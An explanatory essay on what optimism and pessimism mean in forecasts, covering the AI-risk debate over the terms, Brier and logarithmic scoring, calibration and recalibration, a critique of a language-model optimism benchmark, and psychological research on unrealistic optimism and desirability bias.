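# Optimism and Pessimism in Forecasting Hard Technical and Social Outcomes

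## What optimism and pessimism mean in a forecast

Optimism and pessimism ordinarily mean expecting things to go well or badly. Forecasters of hard outcomes, such as whether a drug will pass its trials or an advanced AI system will stay under human control, frequently call each other optimistic or pessimistic, and often treat the label as a reason to discount the prediction. Psychologists, economists and forecasting researchers have gathered much evidence on whether either leaning helps, but much of it is hard to use without first separating the meanings of the two words. People use each word for several things, and one can be present without the others.

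Suppose a manager asks an engineer whether a prototype will work within two years. She says it probably will, and a colleague calls her an optimist. He could mean that, having looked at the test results, she puts a high probability on success, say 80%. He could mean that she is disposed to expect success and would have said "probably" at the start of any project, before seeing test results. He could mean that she is acting as though the prototype were sure to work, by ordering parts and booking the test site. That is a policy, and she could follow it while privately putting the probability of success at 20%. Or he could mean only that she thinks a working prototype would be very good to have, which is a value judgement and implies no particular probability.

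Each of these can occur without the others. A gloomy engineer should still forecast an 80% chance of success if the test results are excellent, and a cheerful one can sincerely forecast 20% if they are terrible.

Wilbur Wright was once in roughly this engineer's position. In May 1900 he wrote in his first letter to the engineer Octave Chanute that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man" (quoted in *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*). In 1901 the glider he tested with his brother Orville flew far worse than published lift tables had led them to expect, and that year he told Orville that men would not fly for fifty years. Two years later they were flying. Wilbur recalled this prediction in a speech in Paris in November 1908, excerpted in *Great Aviation Quotes*. He said the shock of being so wrong had put him off all prediction, but also that he was certain the future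 of aviation would be "magnificent". In 1901, then, Wright thought flight was possible but very unlikely any time soon, and he kept building anyway.

Wright told this story as a successful inventor accepting a gold medal. Inventors who kept working against their own forecasts and failed had no such occasion to tell theirs. The fifty-year remark also doesn't show that Wright was a pessimist by disposition, since he made it in a year of bad test results.

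### Expecting progress and welcoming it

Discussions of AI clearly show the difference between thinking an outcome likely and thinking it good. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made this difference central to a speech at a Berkeley conference. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) sorted people by whether they think engineers can build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), perhaps soon. By that test Clark is "a true technology optimist". Clark also reported being "wired for skepticism" by personality and years as a journalist, and being persuaded only after a decade of watching larger computations produce new abilities. Yet Clark is "deeply afraid" of what is coming, and hopeful but not certain that people can align it, meaning get it to do what they intend. Whether Clark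 counts as an optimist therefore depends on which question is being asked.

In *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink* (2024), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström noted that "techno-optimism" sometimes means only the belief that technology will develop fast. He set that meaning aside to write about whether the consequences will be good. Someone who thinks powerful AI is dangerous has more to worry about if it is also near, so optimism about speed can add to pessimism about consequences. Someone who expects AI to replace humanity, and approves, could also claim to be an optimist.

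Surveys tend to combine how much people expect AI to change the world with whether they expect its effects to be good. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), a survey of AI practitioners and the public, found that 33% of practitioners and 10% of the public viewed AI's long-term impact favourably. It described these results as less optimistic than those of a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, where the figures were 56% of experts and 17% of the public. The question is reasonable, but a favourable answer might come from someone who expects AI to transform the world and likes the prospect, or from someone with a very different forecast, who expects a modestly useful tool and no great harm.

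The value sense is the original one. According to Van Der Lugt's essay *Pessimism*, Jesuit critics coined "optimism" in the early eighteenth century to mock the philosopher Leibniz's doctrine that this is the best of all possible worlds, and then coined "pessimism" for the opposing view. The two sides disagreed about whether the goods of life outweigh its evils. Pierre Bayle, on the pessimist side, thought that one hour of real suffering outweighed five or six comfortable days. That is a claim about how to weigh experiences, and someone who knew exactly what the future held could still accept it. Both words began as insults, and Van Der Lugt remarks that calling someone a pessimist can still discredit them.

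She also writes that most philosophical pessimists expect nothing in particular, rather than the worst, and refuse to take progress for granted. In a forecast, this attitude is closer to wide uncertainty than to a low probability of success.

### Expecting success and working for it

The policy sense causes a different confusion, between a view of the odds and a decision about effort. *Being pluralistic about philosophical pessimism (Part 1)* (2025) observes that politicians often condemn pessimism as a call to apathy. The linguist and activist Noam Chomsky similarly describes a choice between being pessimistic and giving up, and being optimistic and perhaps making the world better. Van der Lugt answers with the case of Albert Camus, who was a central figure in the pessimist tradition and also one of the most politically committed philosophers. She adds that confidence can paralyse too, since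 a person who is sure that climate change will sort itself out has no more reason to act than a person who is sure that it won't. In *Hopeful Pessimism*, she argues that people should avoid fatalism rather than pessimism, and that they can strive for change without expecting to succeed.

The French novelist Romain Rolland wrote of "pessimism of the intelligence" allied with "optimism of the will", a phrase the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci later took up. Häggström accepted something similar in 2017. He treated optimism and pessimism in general as distortions of the evidence, but he thought one kind of optimism was rational, which was to hold a well-calibrated view of the future and then act on the working assumption that the chances of a good one may depend on what people do today. This kind of optimism doesn't require anyone to raise a probability. An engineer who gives a machine a one-in-five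 chance of working may be sensible to order the parts if they are cheap and a working machine would be worth a great deal.

### An argument over the word

In late 2023 two AI researchers, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, started a website called AI Optimists and published an essay arguing that AI is easy to control. They put the risk that future AI will drive humanity extinct at about 1%, as Steven Byrnes reported that December in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Byrnes called himself "much more pessimistic" and disputed particular steps of their reasoning. Up to this point, both sides were using optimism and pessimism to describe probabilities.

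Karl von Wendt, a German novelist who writes about AI risk, used them for an attitude. von Wendt (2023), in *The benefits and risks of optimism (about AI safety)*, left the technical arguments to others and took up "the general stance of optimism", which he defined as a tendency to weigh good outcomes above their expected value and bad outcomes below it. The expected value of an outcome is its worth multiplied by its probability, so a 10% chance of winning £1,000 has an expected value of £100. An optimist in von Wendt's sense treats that chance as worth more, perhaps £300. On this definition optimism is always a departure from sound reckoning, and von Wendt said as much: a true Bayesian, someone who revises probabilities exactly as the evidence warrants, could be neither an optimist nor a pessimist. (He still thought the departure could pay off where the possible loss is small, and that AI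 safety is no such case.)

Belrose replied on the forum LessWrong that she and Pope did not use the term that way at all. They meant "an object-level belief that alignment is easy", which is a claim about AI rather than their own outlook, together with a few ethical and political values. Von Wendt granted that the word has other uses, but said that how people weigh hopes and risks tends to affect the probabilities they assign. He gave himself as an example, saying that when he wants to found a company, he convinces himself that it will work. He also thought that people with a balanced view would have added far more caveats.

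Another commenter called this a bait and switch, arguing that a balanced look at the evidence can lead to a strong conclusion and that people on the forum described themselves as pessimistic about AI all the time without anyone demanding caveats. Commenters had a similar argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the post also appeared. Von Wendt conceded there that some "doomers", possibly including himself, are biased towards bad outcomes, though he thought this bias was good for AI safety on balance.

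Belrose seems to be right about the word "optimism". An estimate of 1% is only as good as the reasons for it, and defining optimism as bias does not change those reasons. Von Wendt's remark about founding companies, however, is a claim about psychology that could be true whatever the word means. If wanting an outcome raises a person's estimate of it, then the estimate partly reflects the wish. No one can tell from a single number whether that happened to Belrose and Pope.

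On the day von Wendt's post appeared, a commenter in a different LessWrong thread about the same essay complained that the words "optimism" and "pessimism" are confusing because they mix up probability, utility (how good or bad the outcome would be) and "steam". *Steam*, a 2022 post by Abram Demski, uses the term to mean something like a person's energy, willpower or interest in a project. The commenter gave examples of how the three can combine. One person may think extinction from AI very unlikely, under 1%, yet find the prospect terrible and see nothing concrete to do about it. The staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group known for its bleak view of AI, might think extinction fairly or extremely likely, and terrible, and have plenty of steam for preventing it. Belrose and Pope think it would be terrible but unlikely, and also have steam. The commenter worried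 that people who call themselves optimists in one sense may start to feel like optimists in the others, and so form false beliefs and make worse decisions.

That scheme leaves out disposition, but someone else in the thread added it and gave a plausible account of how people confuse it with belief. Being cheerful and hopeful is generally a good trait. Because "optimism" means both that trait and the belief that doom is unlikely, people come to feel that holding the belief is also good, when they should be finding out whether it is true.

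The terms are clearest if "optimism" means assigning a high probability to a good outcome, for whatever reason, and "pessimism" means assigning a low one. "Disposition" can then mean a person's general tendency to expect success or failure before looking at the case.

### What it takes to check a forecast

A probability forecast gives the chance, from 0% to 100%, that an event will happen. For example, a commuter might say there is a 70% chance that tomorrow's 8:10 train will be on time. If the train was on time on 140 of the last 200 weekdays, the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in similar past cases, is also 70%. Those 200 weekdays are her reference class, the set of past cases she uses to calculate the base rate. If snow is due tonight, she could use past snowy mornings instead. If the train was on time on three of twelve such mornings, the base rate would be 25%. Those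 mornings are more like tomorrow, but there are only twelve of them.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. The commuter is well calibrated if the train is on time on about 70% of the mornings when she says 70%. One morning can't show whether she is, because even a perfectly calibrated commuter will see the train come late on about 30% of those mornings. For the same reason, the engineer may have made no mistake if she says 80% and the prototype fails.

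A high probability of a good outcome is therefore not in itself a sign of bias. Häggström, who in 2017 used "optimism" to mean a distortion of the evidence, notes that even a 99% probability of things going well would not automatically have counted as optimistic in that sense. If nine in ten comparable prototypes have worked, the engineer's 80% forecast is an optimistic belief, but it is also slightly cautious given the record. Showing that her disposition distorts her forecasts would require many forecasts with known outcomes and a way to score them. No such record can exist for human extinction, which may be part of why people who argue about it turn to each other's temperaments instead.

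The question of whether a hopeful or gloomy disposition is useful divides into three, and the answers could differ. The simplest is whether either disposition makes forecasts more accurate, and calibration is one measure of that.

Accuracy doesn't settle whether optimism or pessimism improves decisions, because a wrong number often leads to the right choice. If the parts are worth ordering at any chance of success above 10%, the engineer should order them whether she believes the chance is 30% or 80%. But her belief may greatly affect how long she keeps going after the first failure. Persisting could get the machine to work, or she could lose two more years on a machine that never will.

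A disposition that harms the individual forecaster may still help a group of researchers as a whole. If everyone in a field judged the options soberly and alike, they might all work on the most promising approach and leave the long shots untried. A few people who overrate their own odd ideas could then be useful to the field, even though they are wrong, on average, about their own chances. This only works if they overrate different ideas, because errors that all favor the same fashionable idea don't add to the variety of approaches being tried.

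## Measuring whether forecasts lean one way

A forecaster's slant is the average probability she gave to good outcomes minus the share of those outcomes that happened. It is positive when she overestimates the chance of good outcomes and negative when she underestimates it. If she gave her projects a 60% chance of success on average and half of them succeeded, her slant is +10 percentage points.

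How much a slant harms accuracy depends on the scoring method. The usual score comes from Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that many grading schemes made it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to predict the weather. He wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to report anything but what they thought.

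The Brier score codes the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, squares the difference between that and the forecast probability, and averages over all the forecasts. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% costs 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. (Brier added up the squares for rain and for no rain, so the original scores run from 0 to 2, twice the modern ones.)

### What a lean costs

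Suppose an event has a true probability p, meaning that events just like it happen that often, and a forecaster reports q. With probability p the event happens and costs her (1 − q)². Otherwise it costs her q². Her expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The p(1 − p) part comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and a forecaster who knows only p cannot avoid it. The (q − p)² part is the penalty for reporting q instead of p. Because the difference is squared, the penalty is the same whether q is too high or too low by the same amount.

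If an event has a 30% chance, a forecaster who says 30% has an expected Brier score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. An optimist who says 50% has 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25, and a pessimist who says 10% also has 0.25, so neither disposition has an advantage in accuracy on this score. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2011) derives the same result. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) credits Leonard Savage with proving in 1971 that the quadratic rule, of which Brier's is a version, is the only rule with this symmetry for yes-or-no events. Small leans also have little effect on the expected score: a 5-point error adds only 0.0025, a sixteenth of what a 20-point error adds.

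The formula also shows that the forecaster does best by reporting exactly what she believes, since any other q raises her expected penalty. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Some reasonable-looking scores lack it, such as one that gives a forecaster points equal to the probability she assigned to whatever happened. If she thinks an event has a 30% chance and says so, she expects 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58 points. If she says 0%, she expects 0.70. Under this rule she should give 0% to every event she thinks unlikely and 100% to every event she thinks likely, so her forecasts would tell a reader very little about what she believed.

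Under a proper scoring rule, honest forecasts earn the best score on average, but someone who wants to win a contest may do better by taking risks. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) quotes the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted to choosing answers to maximise the chance of coming first rather than the chance that each was right. A very optimistic contest entry may therefore be a gamble rather than what the forecaster believes.

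The other common score is the logarithmic score, which penalizes a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. Her penalty is 0.69 if she gave it 50%, 2.30 if she gave it 10%, and infinite if she gave it zero. This score is also strictly proper, but it isn't symmetric. For the event with a 30% chance, the expected penalty is 0.611 for the honest forecaster who says 30%, 0.693 for the optimist who says 50%, and 0.765 for the pessimist who says 10%. The pessimist's error adds almost twice as much to the expected penalty as the optimist's.

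Machete proved that, of two equal and opposite errors, the log score on average penalises the one that expresses more uncertainty less heavily. If success has a 70% chance, for example, a forecaster who says 90% scores worse on average than one who says 50%, so the log score does not always favour optimists. But success on hard problems is usually unlikely, and on a set of such problems the log score does penalise an optimist less than an equally mistaken pessimist.

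The two scores differ most for rare events. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance, and an optimistic forecaster says 0.01% while a pessimistic one says 1.99%. Both are off by 0.99 percentage points, and the Brier score penalizes them equally, by less than 0.0001. The log score penalizes the optimistic forecast about twelve times as much as the pessimistic one. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score to anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021), which compares the two scores for an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance, describes the Brier score as suitable where overconfidence is less dangerous.

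In ordinary use, the choice between the log score and the quadratic score seems to matter much less. Bickel studied five years of a Stanford University exam in which 1,030 students gave a probability to each of four possible answers per question. The two scores ranked the students almost identically, with a correlation of 0.991.

### Slant is only one kind of error

A hypothetical agency funds 100 research projects. Fifty are promising, and 40 of those succeed. The other 50 are weak, and 10 of those succeed. Five people forecast the outcome of every project.

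| Forecaster | Forecast for promising projects (80% succeed) | Forecast for weak projects (20% succeed) | Slant | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0.160 |
| Optimistic slant | 90% | 30% | +10 points | 0.170 |
| Pessimistic slant | 70% | 10% | −10 points | 0.170 |
| Overconfident | 95% | 5% | 0 | 0.183 |
| No discrimination | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.250 |

The overconfident forecaster is too hopeful about promising projects and too gloomy about weak ones, so her errors cancel out and she has no overall slant. Anyone who saw only her forecasts for weak projects would take her for a pessimist. This mistake could easily happen in arguments about hard problems, because people mostly argue about forecasts for hard cases.

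The forecaster who says 50% every time has no slant either, and she is perfectly calibrated, since exactly half of her forecasts came true. But she can't tell a promising project from a weak one. The ability to do so, called discrimination, matters far more here than removing a 10-point slant. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary conclave of 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope will be perfectly calibrated. If she instead gives five front-runners 10% each and the rest 0.5% each, she will look badly calibrated when a front-runner wins, because one in five of her 10% forecasts came true. Yet the second set of forecasts is more useful, and it has a better (lower) Brier score, about 0.0085 against 0.0099.

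A model that ranks cases well can still do harm if its estimates lean one way. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe two models that doctors in Britain could use to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease. The models ranked patients by risk almost equally well, but one generally overestimated the risk. If treatment started at an estimated risk of 20%, the well-calibrated model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and the other would select 206.

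Brier scores can also mislead when people have answered different questions. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who always gives the correct base rate b has an expected score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 when half the events happen and 0.0475 when one in twenty does. A sceptic who gives every ambitious start-up a 5% chance may therefore get an excellent score without knowing anything about them, while someone with real insight into close elections may get a worse score of 0.15. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) advise in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that scores are directly comparable only over exactly the same set of forecasts.

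### Correcting a forecaster's numbers

Brier also published the record of 85 rain forecasts. When the stated chance was between 40% and 59%, it rained 29% of the time, and when it was 80% or more, it rained only half the time. The forecasts separated wet periods from dry ones, but the stated chances were too high, and Brier suggested that the forecaster adjust the scale.

The standard way to do this uses log odds. A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Statisticians call this the logit of 80%. A 50% chance has a logit of zero, and lower probabilities have negative logits. The recalibration model is a straight line in these units:

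logit(corrected probability) = a + b × logit(stated probability)

An analyst fits a and b to a forecaster's past forecasts and their outcomes. If a is 0 and b is 1, the forecasts need no correction. A negative a lowers every probability, which corrects a tendency to overestimate. A b below 1 pulls the forecasts towards 50%, which corrects overconfidence, and a b above 1 pushes them away from 50%. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* uses the model this way to check predictions of medical risk.

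Suppose a forecaster's record gives a = −0.4 and b = 0.8, and she now puts the chance of success at 80%, which is a logit of 1.39. Multiplying by 0.8 and subtracting 0.4 gives 0.71, or a probability of 67%. A 50% forecast has a logit of zero, so only a affects it, and the corrected figure is 40%. Her 10% forecasts hardly change, because she is both optimistic and overconfident, and at the low end optimism raises her forecasts by about as much as overconfidence lowers them.

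Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for diagnosing coronary artery disease. Researchers built it using data from 5,677 patients in Europe and America, and others tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The test gave an intercept (a) of −1.04 and a slope (b) of 0.63, so the model's risk estimates were too high overall and also too extreme. The intercept alone would turn a stated 50% into 26%. Re-estimating the model on the Innsbruck patients made its risk estimates match the outcomes better. Recalibration helps less when forecasts are already good. For example, it only slightly improves prices on the prediction market Manifold.

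The value of a doesn't always measure slant. In the table above, the overconfident forecaster has a = 0 and a b of about 0.47. If she had forecast only the weak projects, she would have said 5% where 20% succeeded, a slant of −15 points, yet the same a and b would fit her forecasts perfectly. Holding b at 1 and estimating only a, as *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* does, measures slant alone in log odds. On the weak projects, that would give her an a of about +1.6 and make her look like a severe pessimist. Only a record that includes promising projects could show that she is overconfident.

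### How many forecasts a verdict needs

A measured slant is partly luck, because each outcome is either 1 or 0 whatever its probability was. For events near 50%, the standard deviation of an outcome is √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. The average over n independent forecasts then has a standard error, the typical size of the error from chance, of 0.5/√n. By a common rule of thumb, a slant should be at least two standard errors from zero before anyone takes it seriously. For a slant of 5 points, this means a standard error of 2.5 points:

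0.5/√n = 0.025, so √n = 20 and n = 400

Working in log odds gives the same answer. The formula in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* implies a standard error of 0.1 for 400 forecasts near 50%. Two standard errors are then 0.2 in log odds, or about 5 percentage points at that probability. Van Calster and colleagues cite a similar figure for drawing a full calibration curve, at least 200 cases in which the event happened and 200 in which it didn't.

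Four hundred forecasts is a minimum. With that many, the two-standard-error test would detect a true slant of exactly 5 points only about half the time, since luck is as likely to shrink the measured slant as to enlarge it. Detecting it four times out of five takes nearly 800 forecasts. With ten forecasts the standard error is 16 points, so even someone who overestimates everything by 20 points would usually go undetected.

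Outcomes vary less when an event's probability is far from 50%, so about 144 forecasts are enough to detect a 5-point slant for events with a 10% chance. But 5 points is a large error at that level. If the true chance is 1%, distinguishing a forecaster who says 1% from one who says 2% takes about 400 forecasts, and only about four of those events would happen.

All of these figures assume independent outcomes. Paleka and colleagues point out that many questions about American politics and the economy in 2025 depended on who won the 2024 presidential election, so a forecaster who guessed the winner could look skilled on all of them. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation ρ, the variance of the average of n outcomes is 0.25 × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. With a correlation of just 0.1, 400 forecasts carry about as much information as ten independent ones, and no number of further forecasts can bring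 the standard error below about 16 points. Forecasts about AI are probably correlated too, since many of them depend on how fast the same few systems improve.

A handful of predictions therefore can't show that someone is a pessimist. A run of extreme misses comes closest to showing it. If someone gave five independent good outcomes a 5% chance each and all five happened, those probabilities were almost certainly too low. But an overconfident forecaster with no general lean could have the same five misses, and we would need her forecasts of likely successes to tell the difference.

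It is much easier to show that one person is more pessimistic than another. If two people answer the same questions and one always gives good outcomes a probability 15 points lower, the difference is clear before any outcomes are known. The outcomes are needed only to find out whose forecasts are closer to the truth.

### Looking for a lean without outcomes

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tried to detect optimism in AI language models without using outcomes at all. They wrote 60 short scenarios about everyday life, study, work, business, health habits and public policy. In one, a student has attended most classes before an exam but still finds some topics unfamiliar. They asked each model for the probability that the student passes and, separately, for the probability that the student doesn't pass, and repeated every question five to ten times. Consistent answers add up to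 100. They defined a model's Skew as

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)) = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

averaged over the scenarios, and called a positive Skew optimistic and a negative one pessimistic.

Cho and Koshiyama tested 16 models, of which 14 were optimistic, with Skews from +4.2 to +16.6. The two pessimistic models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at −5.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at −7.7. On 15 further items that stated the probability or made it easy to calculate, such as a graduate programme that admits 25% of applicants, every model gave the right number. Cho and Koshiyama concluded that models distort probabilities only when they have to construct them.

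Skew doesn't measure optimism. A model that gives success a 70% chance and failure 30% has a Skew of zero, and so does one that gives 99% and 1%, however unlikely success really is. A pessimistic model whose two probabilities add up to 100% also scores zero. In the example in the paper's abstract, a model gives a start-up a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. By the paper's formula this is a Skew of −15, which counts as pessimistic, although the model rates success as nearly five times as likely as failure. An appendix includes a real pair of answers about the student, in which GPT-5.4 gave 72% for passing and 20% for not passing. This response has a Skew of −8 and is also classed as pessimistic.

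The formula treats success and failure the same way. If the model swapped its two answers, giving the student a 20% chance of passing and a 72% chance of not passing, the Skew would still be −8. A measure that does not change under this swap cannot detect a preference for good outcomes over bad ones.

Cho and Koshiyama also report how far each average answer lies from 50 for six of the models, based on a smaller set of runs. Adding 50 to each difference gives the average answer, which can be used to check the labels.

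| Model | Average P(success) | Average P(failure) | Skew | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | −6.6 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | −5.5 |

Three of the five models with a positive Skew rated failure as more likely than success on average. Two of them, Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1, did so by a wider margin than Sonnet 4.6, the only one of the six models that the paper calls pessimistic. The paper defines "classical optimism" as an average above 50 for success and below 50 for failure, and none of the six fits that definition. It defines pessimism as the reverse, which fits only Haiku 4.5 (barely) and Gemini Pro 3.1, yet its main results list both as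 optimistic. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge part of this problem when they describe GPT-5.4-mini's pattern as joint inflation of both answers rather than directional optimism.

Skew does detect a kind of inconsistency. A model with a positive Skew gives too much probability to whichever outcome the question names, and a model with a negative Skew gives too little. This tendency seems stable. When Cho and Koshiyama asked the same questions in six languages, Skew varied far less between languages for a given model than it did between models. Training a raw model to be a chatbot also changed its Skew, raising it in all four pairs of Llama models they compared and lowering it in all five pairs of Qwen models.

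GPT-5.4 gives success an average probability of 54% when asked how likely success is, but an implied 44 or 45% when asked how likely failure is. Its forecasts can therefore look optimistic or pessimistic depending on how the user phrases the question, so it is worth asking both ways.

The difference between the success and failure averages is a better guide to what a model expects, but it doesn't measure slant either. Cho and Koshiyama invented the scenarios, so there are no real outcomes to check the forecasts against, and a model that thinks failure is slightly more likely may be right. They also say that Sonnet 4.6 underestimates opportunities while judging risks almost accurately, but they treat 50% as the correct answer, and nothing in the scenarios supports that. The models showed no slant on the items with stated probabilities, which are the only ones with a known right answer.

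Researchers can look for a lean without knowing the outcomes by keeping the evidence the same and changing only which result the forecaster wants. If the forecast also changes, the forecaster's preference has affected it.

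## How wanting an outcome changes its forecast

In most early research on optimism, psychologists asked people to compare themselves with others rather than holding the evidence constant in this way. In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, Neil Weinstein (1980) asked 258 college students how their own chances of experiencing 42 events differed from their classmates'. The good events included owning a home and living past eighty, and the bad ones included dropping out of college. On average, the students rated their own chances as higher than their classmates' for good events and lower for bad ones. Chance alone would produce differences that large less than one time in a thousand.

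Any one student could be right to claim a below-average risk, since a non-smoker is less likely than the average person to get lung cancer. But a whole class can't be less likely to drop out than its own average, so Weinstein concluded that the students as a group were unrealistic. By 2016, other papers had cited the study more than 1,750 times. Health psychologists worried that people who thought themselves safe would take no precautions.

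### How unbiased people can look optimistic

Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events: a cautionary note*, showed that people with no bias at all can produce the same pattern. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, illustrate this with lung cancer, which about 6% of people in Britain get. Suppose everyone knows for certain whether they will get it. They rate their risk against the average person's on the usual scale, which runs from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). The 6% who will get cancer circle +3. The other 94% have no risk, compared with an average of 6%, and might circle −1. The average answer is then

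0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76

A researcher would read this as optimism, even though everyone knew the truth and answered sensibly. The answers would balance only if the unlucky 6% circled nearly +16, but the scale stops at +3.

A longer scale would not remove the problem entirely. In a sample of 25 people there is a 21% chance that nobody will get lung cancer, and then every accurate answer is below zero. People also tend to overestimate how common rare events are. If a disease affects 5% of people but everyone believes it affects 10%, people who know their own risks exactly will report an average risk of 5%, half of what they believe the average to be.

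These effects lower people's ratings for rare events and raise them for common ones, whether the events are good or bad. Weinstein's students were also optimistic about good events such as owning a home, but the statistical effects could also explain that, because owning a home is common. Rare good events are a more useful test, because wishful people should overrate their chances of them, while the statistical effects alone would make people look pessimistic.

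Harris and colleagues repeated Weinstein's study with rarer good events, asking 102 women at Cardiff University to rate their chances of 40 events compared with the average, on a scale from −5 to +5. The mean rating was −0.32 for bad events, which matches Weinstein's result, but it was −0.46 for good ones. The women rated their chances of a starting salary above £20,000 as better than average (+0.40), but their chances of more than £30,000 (−0.84) or £40,000 (−1.38) as worse. An event's perceived frequency explained 58% of the variation in ratings between events, and its desirability explained none of the rest on its own.

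In 2013 James Shepperd, Weinstein and two colleagues replied to Harris and Hahn in *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism*. They argued that the criticism applies mainly to studies that compare a group's ratings with the average, and that other studies compare people's estimates with what happened to them. That is a fair defence of the claim that people are often too hopeful, but it doesn't establish that wishes are the reason. Someone may underestimate her risk of a disease simply because she doesn't know what causes it.

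### Good news and bad news

Wishes might affect beliefs by changing how people respond to new information. Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Raymond Dolan tested this in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality* (2011). They asked people to estimate their own chances of various misfortunes, such as Alzheimer's disease, told them how often each one happens to people like them, and asked again. People changed their estimates more when the figure was lower than their first estimate than when it was higher. Someone who always did this could stay too hopeful no matter how much accurate information they received.

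Punit Shah and colleagues, including Harris and Hahn, objected in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (2016) that unbiased people can produce this pattern too. One problem is that the experimenters can mistake good news for bad. Suppose a man thinks 30% of people get a disease and that his healthy habits halve the odds, which puts his own risk at 18%. If he learns that the true average is 25%, he should lower his estimate to 14%. But the experimenters would compare the 25% with his original 18% and count it as bad news that he refused to accept. People at above-average risk can cause the opposite mistake, but they are a minority for most serious misfortunes.

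Shah and colleagues found no optimistic updating in five experiments of their own, though they thought every available way of correcting the analysis had serious weaknesses. Neil Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 that those experiments had confounds, and that the asymmetry returned when they corrected for the confounds. In *Optimism where there is none* (2022), Jason Burton, Harris, Shah and Hahn found the same asymmetry for events that people neither wanted nor feared. Wishes can't explain that result, so the standard experiment isn't good evidence of wishful thinking, even if some people do learn more readily from good news.

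### Giving people something to want

Weinstein's and Sharot's studies leave open whether people judge an outcome more probable because they want it, a hypothesis called desirability bias. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, reviewed the experiments that tested this hypothesis directly.

Before the American presidential election of 1932, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. In another study, 93% of more than 1,000 football fans predicted a win for their own team. Krizan and Windschitl thought the large body of evidence of this kind did not settle whether wanting an outcome makes people expect it. People may come to prefer a candidate because they expect him to win, or they may have heard things about him that affect both their preference and their forecast.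 So Krizan and Windschitl counted only studies that varied how desirable the outcome was and gave the forecaster no control over it. Control matters because a runner who badly wants to win may train harder, and then she is right to raise her forecast.

They found the evidence "surprisingly thin" by this standard, with mixed results. They thought wishes might affect forecasts less than they affect other beliefs, because forecasters know that events may soon prove them wrong. Forecasters may also keep their hopes down to avoid disappointment.

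Harris and colleagues later ran a test of this kind on a London campus. They gave people an envelope containing £5, which they would lose if they drew a red counter at least once in four draws from a bag of six counters, one of them red, putting the counter back each time. The true chance of losing was 52%. Other people judged the same game for someone else. Those who could lose their own £5 gave a higher probability of drawing red than those judging for another player, so if their wishes affected the estimate at all, they made it more pessimistic. In an earlier version, people put the chance at 46% on average when the red counter cost somebody £5 and at 37% when it cost nothing, though the second experiment did not show the same overall difference.

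Krizan and Windschitl (2009), in *Wishful Thinking about the Future*, report that wishes affect probability estimates differently from yes-or-no predictions. Five experiments by Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *The desirability bias in predictions*, support an explanation they call biased guessing. A person who thinks a card is equally likely to be red or black still has to name a colour when asked for a prediction, and she may as well name the one she wants, even though she still puts its probability at 50%.

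### Football fans over a season

Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, suspected that laboratory experiments had found so little effect of desire on forecasts because participants did not care enough about a $5 prize. They recruited fans of all 32 teams in America's National Football League. Before each week of the 17-week 2008 season, the fans predicted the winner and margin of the coming games. They could earn up to $3.50 a week for accuracy, the best forecaster each week won a $50 gift card, and a website showed everyone's earnings. The analysis covers 386 fans who answered in at least 14 weeks.

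These fans predicted a win for their favourite team 69% of the time, but those teams won half their games. This bias shrank a little early in the season, then grew again, and was as strong after four months as after four weeks. The fans did get better at telling which games their favourite team would win as the season went on, though their predictions for other games did not improve.

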